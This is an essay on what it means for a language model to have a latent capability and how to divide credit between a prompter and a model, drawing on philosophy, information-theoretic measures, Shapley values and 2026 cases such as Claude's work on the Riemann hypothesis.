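Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis to machine learning. Roughly, a model can do X if there are background conditions in which it reliably succeeds at X when it "tries" to. They explain the parts of this definition by considering whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries.

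To test Kevin, we have to decide how good the light is, how long he gets with each vase and whether he can pick it up. A bad choice of these background conditions could make him look less able than he is. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin count nearly everything outside the weights and architecture as a background condition, including the wording of the prompt, any worked examples, the sampling method and even how the software splits text into tokens. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) adopts this division and adds the token or query budget to the background conditions.

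Harding and Sharadin argue that a fair comparison uses the conditions that suit each model best, even if those conditions differ. Olmo did well with "Okay" and Qwen3-14B with "Alright,", and it would be odd to conclude that their abilities differ because they needed different words.

In their sense, a model tries to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X, which doesn't require a will. They propose testing this by changing the prompt. If a model that answers 57 to 23 + 34 is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "+" becomes "plus". If the prompt is instead "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", the answer is still correct, but it would probably be 57 for any other sum too, so the model is repeating a number rather than adding. A model that passes the test but gives a wrong answer has tried and failed.

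Requiring reliability excludes lucky guesses. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its prompt and picks every token at random. It might print a correct proof of anything by chance, but almost no claims that it has an ability would be true. Harding and Sharadin set no minimum success rate because the right one depends on the ability. For something harmful, such as writing hate speech, a single success may be cause for concern.

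Even reliable success can be a coincidence. Kevin might get every vase right because he has seen them all before, or because the forgeries in the test happen to be in worse condition. Testing him on new vases would reveal this. A language model can likewise succeed because it has memorised the test questions, and researchers can check for this by giving it new ones.

This account suits base models well, since a model that follows a question with more questions isn't trying to answer it. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples help partly by getting a model to try the intended task, while prompts for step-by-step reasoning make it more likely to succeed when it does try. The "Okay" cue seems to do both, since without it Olmo sometimes failed by not attempting the problem and sometimes by answering with no working.

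The test for trying is harder to apply than the addition example suggests. A base model's sampled answers to the same prompt can differ, and an extra line break, which is irrelevant to any sum, changed Olmo's accuracy by 50 points. Testers would have to compare how often each answer occurs instead of looking at single outputs.

Discarding questions with unstable answers would also make the model look too reliable. Correct answers tend to be more consistent than wrong ones, so this would remove many of the failures. Harding and Sharadin do warn against claiming an ability when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

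Harding and Sharadin also acknowledge a case that resembles the red candy. Suppose training worked so well that a model would never try to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. Perhaps it would succeed if it tried, but it seems wrong to say that it still can. They suggest that the definition could also require that the model have some practically available action that leads to the result, and that the probability of the model taking that action could measure how available it is.

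With this addition, whether a competence counts as an ability depends largely on who supplies the opening. The version of Olmo retrained with "chicken" in place of "okay" almost never wrote "Okay" itself, but the word still worked when someone else typed it. If an ability could be reached only through such an opening, the model would almost never reach it on its own, though any user could easily draw it out by typing the opening.

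The clause about "some background conditions" is also too permissive. Harding and Sharadin use the "trying" test to exclude prompts that contain the answer for the model to repeat. But if the prompt contains a complete procedure for finding the answer, the output will change with the numbers but not with the phrasing, so the model will pass the test.

*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is a single fixed network, of the kind used in language models, that can compute any computable function if given the right prompt. If every prompt is allowed, that network has every ability that a computer program could have, but it is more like a computer that still needs a program.

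### A range of inputs or a circuit

Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, point out that researchers have no agreed definition of a capability, and describe several candidates. One of them defines it by success over a stated range of inputs, called a domain:

f|_A ≈ g

Here f is the function the model computes, g is the function we are interested in, such as addition, and A is the set of inputs on which the two approximately agree. A model might be able to add whole numbers below a million but not numbers with 30 digits, so anyone who claims that a model can add has to say over which numbers.

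Some recent definitions take a similar approach. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test questions. A single failure doesn't count against the capability, because ambiguous wording or faulty scoring may have caused it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a minimum probability of solving a task, to separate a stable capability from lucky guesses.

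We can make claims about latent capability precise by defining capability by domain, but that doesn't settle them. Olmo succeeds over a fairly small domain when the inputs are problems with nothing added, and over a much larger one when each problem is followed by a blank line and "Okay". The weights are the same in both cases, so we still have to decide which result to count as what the model can do.

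Under the rival definition, a model can add if it contains a circuit for addition, whether or not that circuit is ever active. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out a particular computation. This definition fits hidden abilities very well, because an ability can be present even if no ordinary prompt reveals it. Anwar and colleagues suggest that it might also give better assurance about what a model could do after further training.

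A large network contains so many parts that some can perform a task by chance. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports that a large enough untrained network contains a smaller one that classifies images as well as a trained network does. The researchers found the smaller network by choosing which weights to keep, without changing any of them.

*What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) did the same with translation. Part of a random network scored 29.45 BLEU on a standard test. Adding word representations from a trained model raised the score to 34.14, 98% of what a small trained network achieved.

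If a random network can translate only after someone chooses which of its weights to keep, it would be strange to say that it could translate all along. Someone could cross out letters on a long enough page of random letters until only a sonnet remained, but that person would have written the sonnet. Finding a good set of weights to keep is a way of training the network. Each decision to keep or drop a weight can carry up to 1 bit of information, so the decisions for a million weights can carry up to a million bits.

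The definition works better if it requires a circuit that the model uses on some ordinary text, without anyone rewiring the network. Unlike the random translator, a model trained to do a task well only after a password meets this condition, because the password activates the circuit. Anwar and colleagues also suggest combining the two definitions by looking for parts of a network that reliably compute a function over a limited set of inputs. This is currently hard for most abilities because researchers can identify only a few circuits with confidence.

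### Three answers about undrawn competence

On one view, a competence that nobody has yet drawn out is still the model's own ability. The model needs the right prompt to exercise it, as a pianist needs a piano to play, and the ordinary way of asking masks the ability by keeping it from showing.

Another answer is that the model has only a capacity to acquire the ability, as an English child can learn French but can't speak it yet. Some of the training experiments support this comparison. In one, a model couldn't combine string operations until it learned to through reward training.

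The ability might also belong to the model and the prompter together. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis describes a disc that would cause a sensation of yellow in him if he and the disc came together. We could say that the disc is disposed to affect Lewis, that Lewis is disposed to respond to it, or that the pair has a disposition. Lewis thinks it doesn't matter which we say in simple cases. The blogger nostalgebraist similarly described a prompter and a model as a single "super-system".

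The table applies each answer to the same five cases, with no limit on what the prompter may supply.

| Case | The model's own ability | Only a capacity to acquire it | Model and prompter together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A two-token cue, such as a blank line and "Okay" | The model could already solve the problems | The model gains the ability when it gets the cue | The ability belongs to the model and whoever supplies the cue |
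| A prompt containing the solution method | The model could already do the task, since some prompt works | The model picks up the method from the prompt | The prompter has the method and the model carries it out |
| One success in 1,000 samples | The model has the ability but rarely shows it | Training might turn rare successes into an ability | The model produces the answer and someone picks it out |
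| A hidden ability behind a password | The ability is present but masked | The model gains the ability when it gets the password | The ability belongs to the model and whoever knows the password |
| A random network | The network can do almost anything | The network could learn many things | The network and a suitable prompter can do almost anything |

Each column contains at least one absurd result, and in each the absurdity comes from ignoring what the outside help contains.

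### Limits on outside help

Counting every undrawn competence as the model's own ability gives the wrong result when the network is random or when the prompt contains the method. Two limits on the prompter's help would prevent these errors.

The prompter should have to choose the help before seeing the problem and use it unchanged on a wide range of problems. This rule excludes prompts that contain the answer. It also separates two uses of the same words, which counting the words can't do. "Try induction" is a general instruction if it comes before every problem in a test. But if a mathematician types it after reading one problem and seeing that induction will work, the prompt contains an important part of the solution.

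The help also shouldn't supply the method. One check is to give the same help to a system that can follow instructions but hasn't learned the task. A clear written procedure for long division would let many people divide who couldn't before, so the procedure contains the method, whereas "Okay" wouldn't help them. Researchers can sometimes make a similar comparison with an earlier version of the same model, as they did in the experiments with small blue circles.

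A model that has to be given the method may still have the separate ability to apply it. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, could usually do altered arithmetic when the rule was stated, but was much worse at working out the rule. Some disagreements about latent capability would disappear if people said what information the model was given.

The comparison with a child learning French fails in the opposite direction, because not every kind of help is a lesson. If a fluent French speaker answers in English until someone says "in French, please", the request doesn't teach the speaker any French. "Okay" didn't teach Olmo any mathematics either, and a password doesn't teach a model an ability its developers already trained into it.

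The comparison becomes much more accurate if we count help as a lesson only when it supplies something about the task that the system lacked and needed. It then fits the random network and skills that training has to assemble from parts. It only partly fits the prompt containing the method, because the model has the method only while the prompt is there, whereas a child who has learned French still knows it the next day.

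Assigning the ability to the model and prompter together has the drawback that the ability would depend on who was present. Once someone has found a good cue, a short program can add it to every problem, and the model will still solve 78% of the problems without further help from that person. If helping in this way were enough to share an ability, examiners would share their students' ability to answer every question they set.

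Harding and Sharadin suggest that if a part of the set-up stays fixed in every test, it makes sense to treat it as part of the model. A developer who builds "Okay" into the software has produced a system that solves the problems without a partner.

Philosophers distinguish between narrow and wide abilities. A narrow ability depends only on a thing's internal constitution, while a wide ability also depends on its surroundings. Two copies of the same weights therefore have the same narrow abilities even if an expert uses one and a beginner uses the other, but what the expert can accomplish with the model may be very different from what the beginner can. Harding and Sharadin give the example of inexperienced programmers who might be able to create malware using a model that can't create it by itself.

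An ability is best described as joint when the partner has to keep making choices that depend on the particular problem. This was the case when a base model took one token in 25 from its reward-trained counterpart, because each of those tokens depended on the text so far. A person who picks the best of ten story openings also makes such a choice, but only once.

One success in 1,000 samples is the hardest case, because whether it counts as an ability depends on the task and on who selects the correct answer. The philosopher Anthony Kenny pointed out that someone drawing from a face-down pack can pick a card that is either red or black, but can't pick a red one on request, or a black one. Similarly, a model may be able to write 1,000 answers that include a correct one without being able to write a correct answer on request.

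A model with this success rate is doing no better than guessing if the answer is a three-digit number. Luck is not a plausible explanation for a long, valid proof, but the model still can't reliably prove the theorem in one attempt.

Suppose a program checks the proofs and the model gets 5,000 attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one valid proof is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or about 99.3%. The checker works the same way for every theorem and doesn't need to know the proof in advance, so it satisfies both limits on outside help. The model and checker together can therefore reliably prove theorems of this kind within 5,000 attempts. If a mathematician has to read the attempts instead, success also depends on the mathematician's ability to recognise a valid proof, so the ability to prove the theorem belongs to the model and the mathematician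 together.

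## Measuring how much the human contributes

Readers of early GPT-3 stories often couldn't tell how much of the quality came from a person discarding bad continuations. In the blog post *Quantifying curation*, the pseudonymous writer janus suggested reporting this contribution in bits. A prompter who keeps one of n continuations supplies up to log₂ n bits, so choosing one of four supplies up to 2 bits. The bits from successive choices add up, so a story of 50 paragraphs, each picked from four, contains up to 100 bits of curation.

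The figure is a maximum because some choices are less selective. Someone who rejects only the worst of four continuations and takes any of the others supplies log₂(4/3), or about 0.4 bits.

### A tally for one picture

Gwern extended this kind of counting to everything a user does in *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*. The example is a picture of a staring eye in a jar, made with the image generator Midjourney for a website's error page. These are Gwern's estimates of the most that each input could have supplied:

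| Input | Bits |
|---|---|
| Personal taste, learned from over 9,000 earlier ratings | 13 |
| A reference for the drawing style | 9 |
| A prompt of about eight words | 20 |
| Five to ten rounds of picking the best of four | 20 |
| Erasing and redoing part of the picture | 2 |
| Choosing how to enlarge it | 1 |
| Total | 65 |

A careless blogger who types one to three words and takes the first picture adds fewer than 10 bits, by the same reckoning.

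The numbers are rough, and at least one may not be an upper bound. Gwern counts the ratings as a single choice among 9,000, or about 13 bits. If each rating was a choice between two pictures, it could carry up to 1 bit, and together they could carry far more than 13. But the ratings also shaped many other pictures, so it isn't clear how many of those bits to count toward this one.

### Intent per word

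Sixty-five bits would be a large part of a haiku but a tiny part of a novel. Kreminski (2024), in *The Dearth of the Author in AI-Supported Writing*, therefore compares what the author decided with the size of the result:

intent ratio = author's decisions / length of the finished work

Kreminski estimates that someone who writes 1,500 words without a model makes at least 1,500 decisions. Grammar determines a few of the words, but the writer also has to decide on the argument, the order and the tone. If the same person types a 15-word instruction and a model expands it to 1,500 words, the number of human decisions per word falls to roughly a hundredth of what it was.

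*Endless Forms Most Similar* (Kreminski, 2025) explains the effect by noting that everything in an output must come from the model, the prompt or the random numbers used in sampling. The model is the same for everyone, so people who ask for a "cat pirate" all get a typical cat dressed as a typical pirate. More detailed prompts produced pictures that suggested particular settings and stories.

The ratio is hard to calculate because Kreminski's "intent" includes even the vague feelings that lead an artist to accept one version and reject another. A viewer can't estimate it from the finished work either. Kreminski shows a grid of the many pictures that one artist generated and discarded on the way to a final image. Far more of the artist's intent went into the final image than into the first picture, but the two are the same size.

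### A percentage for the human

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, proposed a ratio that a program can calculate. (This is not the Xie team that explained few-shot prompting as Bayesian inference.) The program measures the surprisal of a finished text twice, once following the human's prompt and once with nothing before it:

human contribution = 1 − surprisal(text | prompt) / surprisal(text)

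If an article has a surprisal of 1,000 bits by itself and 400 bits after the prompt, the human contributed 60%. A person who hands over a complete draft for polishing scores high, because the draft makes the polished version easy to predict.

The test of the measure used 2,000 each of news articles, poems, patent abstracts and scientific paper abstracts. Models worked from the full text, a summary, a title or, except for the poems, just a subject. The scores fell in that order, as they should when the human provides less. Human judges also compared 1,500 pairs of cases and agreed with the measure 95.93% of the time about which involved more human contribution. Every pair had scores more than 10 points apart, so this agreement is less impressive than it sounds. In real conversations with ChatGPT, a request to edit a text scored 92.86% and a request for creative writing scored 16.14%.

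The formula doesn't account for selection. Someone who reads 256 drafts and keeps the best gets the same score as someone who typed the same prompt and received that draft on the first try. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that selecting and editing can be significant creative work, and that information is not the same as creativity.

The score is also easy to inflate. In *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) asked models to write news articles from a title and include eight random codes, such as PX-7A9-A11. The codes were easy to predict, but only from the prompt. Including them raised the average score from 55% to 75% across 300 articles by Llama-3.1-8B. In a smaller comparison, a title with codes scored higher than a summary of the article's key ideas, although the codes had nothing to do with the news.

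This happens because a text's score is an average of the scores of its parts, weighted by their surprisal rather than their importance to the reader. Suppose the body of an article has 400 bits of surprisal and a score of 40%, and the codes have 100 bits and a score of 95%. The codes carry a fifth of the surprisal, so the total score is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 95, or 51%.

The score also depends on which prompt the examiner has. The articles that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote from prompts with codes averaged 85% when the program had the full prompt, and 15% when it had the same request without the codes. A company with complete records and a teacher who had seen only the request could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same essay.

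Even a complete record doesn't show who wrote the prompt. Suppose a prompt accounts for 80% of a text. If the person wrote it, the human contribution is 80%, but if the person pasted it from another chatbot, the contribution is zero. The records are identical, so a method that uses only the record must give the same answer in both cases and be wrong by at least 40 percentage points in one of them. Amin and colleagues prove this in general and conclude that nobody can certify a human contribution without evidence of how the text came about.

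In *Value Over Language Model*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) object that Xie and colleagues' measure compares the prompt with no text at all, even though every user has to at least name a task. They instead compare a document with what a model writes from the task description alone, an idea they borrowed from a baseball statistic that rates players against a cheap replacement.

The method breaks the document into pieces of content, such as claims, and has a model write a new version from them. It measures how unlikely a model given only the task would be to write that version. It then removes content step by step until the rewritten versions are no more unlikely than ones made the same way from the model's own document. The score is the share of content removed. If 15 of a review's 20 claims must be removed, the score is 75%.

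This method suits a case that Sharma and colleagues describe, in which a reviewer notices that a proof fails when n = 2 and asks a model to write up the criticism. The reviewer gets credit for the observation no matter who chose the words. But unexpected content still raises the score, so an unusual mistake could probably raise it as much as an unusual insight.

### A cue, a selector and an answer key

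Bits can set an upper limit on the information an intervention could have supplied, although they are a poor measure of authorship. For example, if the answer to a contest problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, it holds log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of information for someone who knows nothing about the problem.

In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, Olmo-3-7B's cue had a probability of 0.14, or about 2.8 bits. The figure is uncertain by a bit or two, which doesn't affect the comparison. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," had a probability of 0.04, or 4.6 bits.

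These probabilities limit how much a cue can help. If Olmo produces the opening 14% of the time anyway, its ordinary accuracy already includes those successes:

P(correct) ≥ P(cue) × P(correct | cue)

Supplying the cue can multiply the model's accuracy by at most 1/0.14, or about 7. A model guessing blindly among the 1,000 numbers would be right 0.1% of the time, so the cue could raise its accuracy to at most about 0.7%. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 42% to 78%, which is less than double.

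Selection has a similar limit. Keeping one of 256 outputs supplies up to 8 bits and can multiply the chance of success by at most 256. In general, b bits of either kind can multiply that chance by at most 2ᵇ.

However, a selector can use those bits to pass on the answer. Suppose a program prints 256 different numbers at random. The correct answer is among them about a quarter of the time, and a selector with the answer key will pick it out. In those cases, the selector has supplied 8 of the 10 bits, luck has supplied the other 2, and the program has done no mathematics. A fixed cue can't pass on answers this way, because it is the same for every problem.

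| Intervention | Bits supplied, at most | Can multiply the chance of success by, at most | Bits about this problem's answer, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking one of four outputs with the answer key | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Supplying Olmo's cue | 2.8 | 7 | 0 |
| Picking one of 256 outputs with the answer key | 8 | 256 | 8 |
| Stating the answer | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |

With a majority vote in place of the answer key, the last column would be 0 for both kinds of picking.

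### Why bits don't measure value

The number of bits needed to specify a word can vary widely even when the word's effect on accuracy barely changes. When Olmo's answer began with "Okay" alone, without the period and blank line, its accuracy was 74.9%, slightly lower than with the full cue. But directly after the prompt, "Okay" was on average the 542nd most probable token. A token at that rank can't have a probability above 1/542, so specifying it takes at least 9 bits. A prompter who used "Okay" alone would have supplied about three times as much information as with the full cue and got a slightly worse result.

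A short hint can also hold the key idea. Suppose a model is equally likely to try any of 16 standard techniques on a theorem, and only one works. A mathematician who names the right one supplies 4 bits, fewer than a random letter and digit would. Those 4 bits could raise the chance of a proof from 5% to 80%. The count would be the same whether the mathematician spent a month finding the right technique or guessed it.

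Gwern noticed this gap between information and effort while making pictures. A picture of an eye in a jar contained roughly six times as much information as a typical blog illustration but took closer to 100 times as much work. Much of that work went into rejecting pictures that were malformed or missed the point. Gwern estimates that a perfect image model would have produced the exact image from scratch after fewer than 30 rounds of choosing one picture from four.

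The number of bits the human supplies also depends on the model. If a better model would use the right technique half the time without being told, the mathematician who names it supplies only 1 bit. The mathematician's idea is the same, but it adds less to what the model would have done anyway.

### Replacing the prompter

A more practical way to measure a prompter's contribution is to put someone or something else in the same position:

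contribution = result with the prompter − result with the substitute

The substitute might be a novice, another expert or a program. A search program found Olmo's cue without an answer key, so by this measure a person who typed that cue would have contributed nothing beyond what a program could.

Wang and colleagues also tried other substitutes. When the reward-trained version of Olmo wrote the opening and the base model wrote the rest, accuracy reached about the level of reward training. Editing the base model's weights to make it more likely to choose the opening itself gave similar gains. When they trained both base models with rewards and no cue, Olmo needed about 100 steps to reach the accuracy that the cue gave at once, and Qwen needed about 50. This gives some idea of how much training the cue replaces, though anyone who knows the cue can supply it with almost no effort.

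*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, in which people made at least ten attempts to reproduce a target picture with an image generator. The analysis covered 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts. Each participant used DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting the prompts, and didn't know which. The design separates the user's contribution from the model's unusually well, although these are not base language models.

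The researchers scored each prompt by how closely its pictures resembled the target, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than people using DALL-E 2, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24% longer, with about the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words probably described more of the picture.

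To find out how much of the improvement came from these prompts, Jahani and colleagues ran the old prompts on the new model and the new prompts on the old one. Switching to the new model improved the old prompts' results by 0.0084, and switching to the new prompts on that model added another 0.0079. They conclude that about half of the improvement came from the better model and half from people adapting to it.

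GPT-4's automatic rewriting of prompts eliminated 58% of the improvement from DALL-E 3, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 76%. GPT-4 often added details or slightly changed the meaning. It had only the user's words and couldn't compare the pictures with the target, so this did not test how well a program could do with the same information as a person.

A prompter's skill seems to matter less when the model is better. DALL-E 3 helped weaker performers more than stronger ones. The benefit from adapting prompts didn't clearly vary with skill, although the experiment could have missed a modest difference. None of the participants were expert prompt engineers, and they had only about 25 minutes, so a professional with weeks to practice might be much harder to replace.

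### When the order changes the answer

The conclusion that people and the model each supplied half of the improvement depends on which change comes first. These are the scores for the four combinations, measured from the old prompts on the old model:

| Prompts | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | 0.0084 |
| Written for DALL-E 3 | 0.0020 | 0.0164 |

If the model changes first, it accounts for 0.0084 of the improvement, or 51%. If the prompts change first, they add only 0.0020, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, because the earlier model couldn't follow the longer prompts. Changing the model then adds the remaining 0.0144, or 88%.

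The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, deals with this by averaging over every order in which the parties could join. With two parties, A and B, the formula is:

share of A = ½ × [v(A) − v(nobody)] + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)]

Here v is the result a given group can achieve. In the picture experiment, the model's share is the average of 0.0084 and 0.0144, which is 0.0114 (about 70%), and the prompts' share is 0.0050 (about 30%). These percentages apply only to the improvement over DALL-E 2, not to the pictures as a whole.

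The same calculation can be applied to Olmo's cue, the word "Okay". Olmo's accuracy is 42% without the cue and 78% with it, and the cue without a model scores 0%. The model's share is the average of 42 and 78, or 60 points. The cue adds 0 points alone and 36 points with the model, so its share is the average, 18 points, or 23% of the total. The calculation leaves out whoever wrote the problems, so it gives them no credit.

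Suppose a mathematician thinks of a lemma but can't complete the proof, and a model could complete it but would never think of the lemma. Each scores 0 alone, and together they score 1. The formula gives each half.

It would give the same answer if the mathematician had worked on the lemma for a year or thought of it in a minute. Jahani and colleagues use a simple theoretical model in which the same thing happens:

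quality = 1 − exp(−capacity × skill × effort)

If either the machine's capacity or the user's effort is zero, the quality of the result is zero. The Shapley value therefore divides credit equally between machine and user for any positive values of capacity, skill and effort, so an equal split may reflect only that both were necessary.

The formula accounts for substitutes if they are included as parties. Suppose any one of nine mathematicians could have supplied the lemma. The model now gets 90% of the credit, and the mathematicians share the other 10%, or about 1% each. If there were one mathematician and nine interchangeable models, the mathematician would get 90%. So the prompter's share can fall because other people learn the same skill, or rise because more companies release equally good models.

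The result also depends on who counts as a separate party. Suppose success requires a model and three human jobs: posing the problem, wording the prompt and picking the output. If one person does all three jobs, that person and the model each get half the credit. If a different person does each job, the three people and the model each get a quarter, so the human share rises to three-quarters for the same work.

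## Who deserves the credit: arguments and recent cases

Before a formula can divide a score, someone has to decide who the parties are and what each of them did. Most arguments about credit are about those decisions. In the fall of 2026, people were arguing about who deserved credit for two of the most famous problems in mathematics.

### The questioner and the horse

Around 1904, crowds in Berlin came to watch a horse named Hans tap out the answers to sums with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans succeeded only when the questioner knew the answer and Hans could see the questioner. Questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up when the count was right, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw them move. Most didn't know they were doing it.

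The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that people can steer language models to right answers without meaning to. If a user rejects each wrong answer and asks again until a right one appears, the model is only guessing, and the user, who knows the right answer, decides when to stop. Kambhampati therefore credits the user with the final accuracy.

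Kambhampati's group had evidence for this from planning problems. GPT-4 wrote correct plans for only about a third of a set of block-stacking problems. When a program checked each plan and returned the errors it found, the success rate rose to 82% within 15 rounds. In another test, on coloring the points of a network so that no two connected points match, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) found that the content of the criticism hardly mattered. The model did better mainly because it had more tries and a checker that stopped it at a correct one.

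Pfungst's method also suggests a reply, which is to use a questioner who doesn't know the answer. The program that found "Okay" had no answer key, so it was such a questioner. Kambhampati's group later gave the block problems to o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, and it solved 97.8% of them without anyone steering it. When the researchers gave the blocks and actions meaningless names, it still solved 52.8%. So the argument is right about some conversations with some models, but not about prompting in general.

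The comparison with Clever Hans also needs adjusting for open problems, where no questioner knows the answer. An expert can still steer the model by telling it which approaches are promising and which are hopeless, but this leaves the model with much more to do than Hans had.

### Skill that developers buy

François Chollet, an AI researcher, gave a reason to credit the developers in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Developers can get almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in enough knowledge or training on enough data. A chess program's strength may therefore tell us more about its programmers than about the program. Chollet proposed to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that are new to it. In simplified form:

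intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [skill × difficulty of generalizing / (prior knowledge + experience)]

If two systems reach the same skill on equally unfamiliar tasks, but one needed 100 times as much knowledge and experience, that system's score is a hundredth of the other's.

By Chollet's measure, the billions of tokens of worked reasoning in Olmo 3's training count against the model. But they don't show that somebody else solved the problems. A student who had ten years of tutoring may be less gifted than the exam result suggests, but the student still sat the exam. Chollet's argument is mainly about ability, and less about who deserves credit for a particular success.

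Developers also can't supply an answer that nobody has. Chollet treats the ability to handle situations new to both the system and its developers as a separate category. A proof of an open problem looks like a good example of this ability, although the training data may have contained all the ideas the proof combines.

### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for other people. By extension, a mathematician and a language model might form one thinker, and it would then make little sense to ask how much each contributed.

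Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that being closely connected to a mind doesn't make something part of it. Otto's notebook is also a poor analogy for a language model. Otto always has the notebook with him, trusts it without checking, and wrote the entries himself. A mathematician can't safely trust a model's proof without checking it, and the model may produce ideas the mathematician has never had.

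The argument extends Otto's mind but gives the notebook no mind of its own. If a model were part of the prompter in the same way, the prompter would get all the credit, even for outputs they did not expect, which is an odd result. A better comparison is a ship's navigation team, which the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). The team works out the ship's position together, but the captain can still ask which sailor misread a bearing. Similarly, even if the prompter and model together are the thinker, we can ask what each of them did.

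### Asking a stranger the way

Philosophers who study knowledge have had a similar argument about credit. John Greco proposed that people know something when they deserve credit for believing the truth, that is, when their own abilities explain why they got it right. In *Why We Don't Deserve Credit for Everything We Know* (2007), Jennifer Lackey replied with the case of a visitor to Chicago who gets off a train and asks the first adult in sight the way to the Sears Tower. The stranger knows the city well and gives perfect directions. The visitor now knows where the tower is, but the stranger's knowledge explains almost all of the success.

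Greco answered with an example from soccer. A player receives a brilliant pass in front of an open goal and kicks the ball in. The passer deserves most of the credit, but the scorer deserves some. If the ball bounces in off the head of a player who wasn't looking, that player deserves none. So a person can earn credit without contributing the most, as long as their own ability played a part.

This account also explains why people can agree on the facts and still disagree about credit. Greco holds that the cause we pick out in an explanation depends partly on what is unusual and what interests us. We blame a fire on the spark and ignore the oxygen, because oxygen is nearly always there. In a laboratory that is supposed to be free of oxygen, we would blame the oxygen leak. Whether the model or the prompter seems to explain a success likewise depends on which one we take for granted.

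### Guiding Claude to the Riemann hypothesis

The 2026 cases involve heavily post-trained systems, so they provide little evidence about latent capability in base models. But the arguments about credit apply to them equally, and far more was at stake in them.

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's model. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

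Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of the work. By that account, Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches from a simplified setting and guided the search toward a situation where something similar might work for the real problem. After that, Alpöge says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

Alpöge says Claude did something astonishing dozens of times, and gives one example. Stepanov's proof of an easier relative of the hypothesis relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function equals zero at the same point. Multiplicity has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude were looking for a substitute in chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using a chain of √X lifts for a sum of length X, which means 1,000 lifts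 for a sum of length one million.

People drew opposite conclusions from this. *用Claude证明黎曼猜想的90后数学家，收到了致命威胁* (听雨, 2026) reports that some commenters thought Claude had proved the hypothesis and Alpöge had only pulled the trigger. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) credits "judicious and patient prompting". *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) gives Alpöge the most credit. Marcus, who had given GPT-3 the grape juice story in 2020, argues that the proof required extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician and that current AI could not have found it alone. He adds that the work relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics built by hundreds of people or more.

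Alpöge and Marcus disagree less than it seems. Both say that Alpöge chose the direction, and Marcus doesn't deny that Claude did much of what followed. But calling the guidance essential is a claim about what Claude would have done without it, and we can't learn that from Alpöge's account.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, had earlier asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and over the next day and a half it coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent messages like "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

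The Riemann hypothesis is that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, an infinite set of points, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2% by combining several lines of published research, but did not prove the hypothesis itself. Sumner's encouragement contained no mathematics. Anthropic thinks it helped Claude get past its initial doubts, though nobody seems to have run the same attempt without it. Almost anyone, or a short program, could have sent those messages.

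The August attempt is some evidence for Marcus, since Claude had the same goal without a mathematician's guidance and fell short. But the two attempts also differed in other ways. Alpöge's timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a result about Stepanov's method, to November 16. Alpöge and Claude therefore had a new result to build on and 41 days to work, and the model may have been better. A fair test would give the same model the same published results and the same amount of computing, with Sumner sending the messages.

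Kambhampati's argument doesn't fit this case well, because Alpöge didn't already know a proof that he could recognize in Claude's output. The soccer analogy fits better. Alpöge set Claude up to score, but the shot was difficult, and Claude's part took at least as much skill as his.

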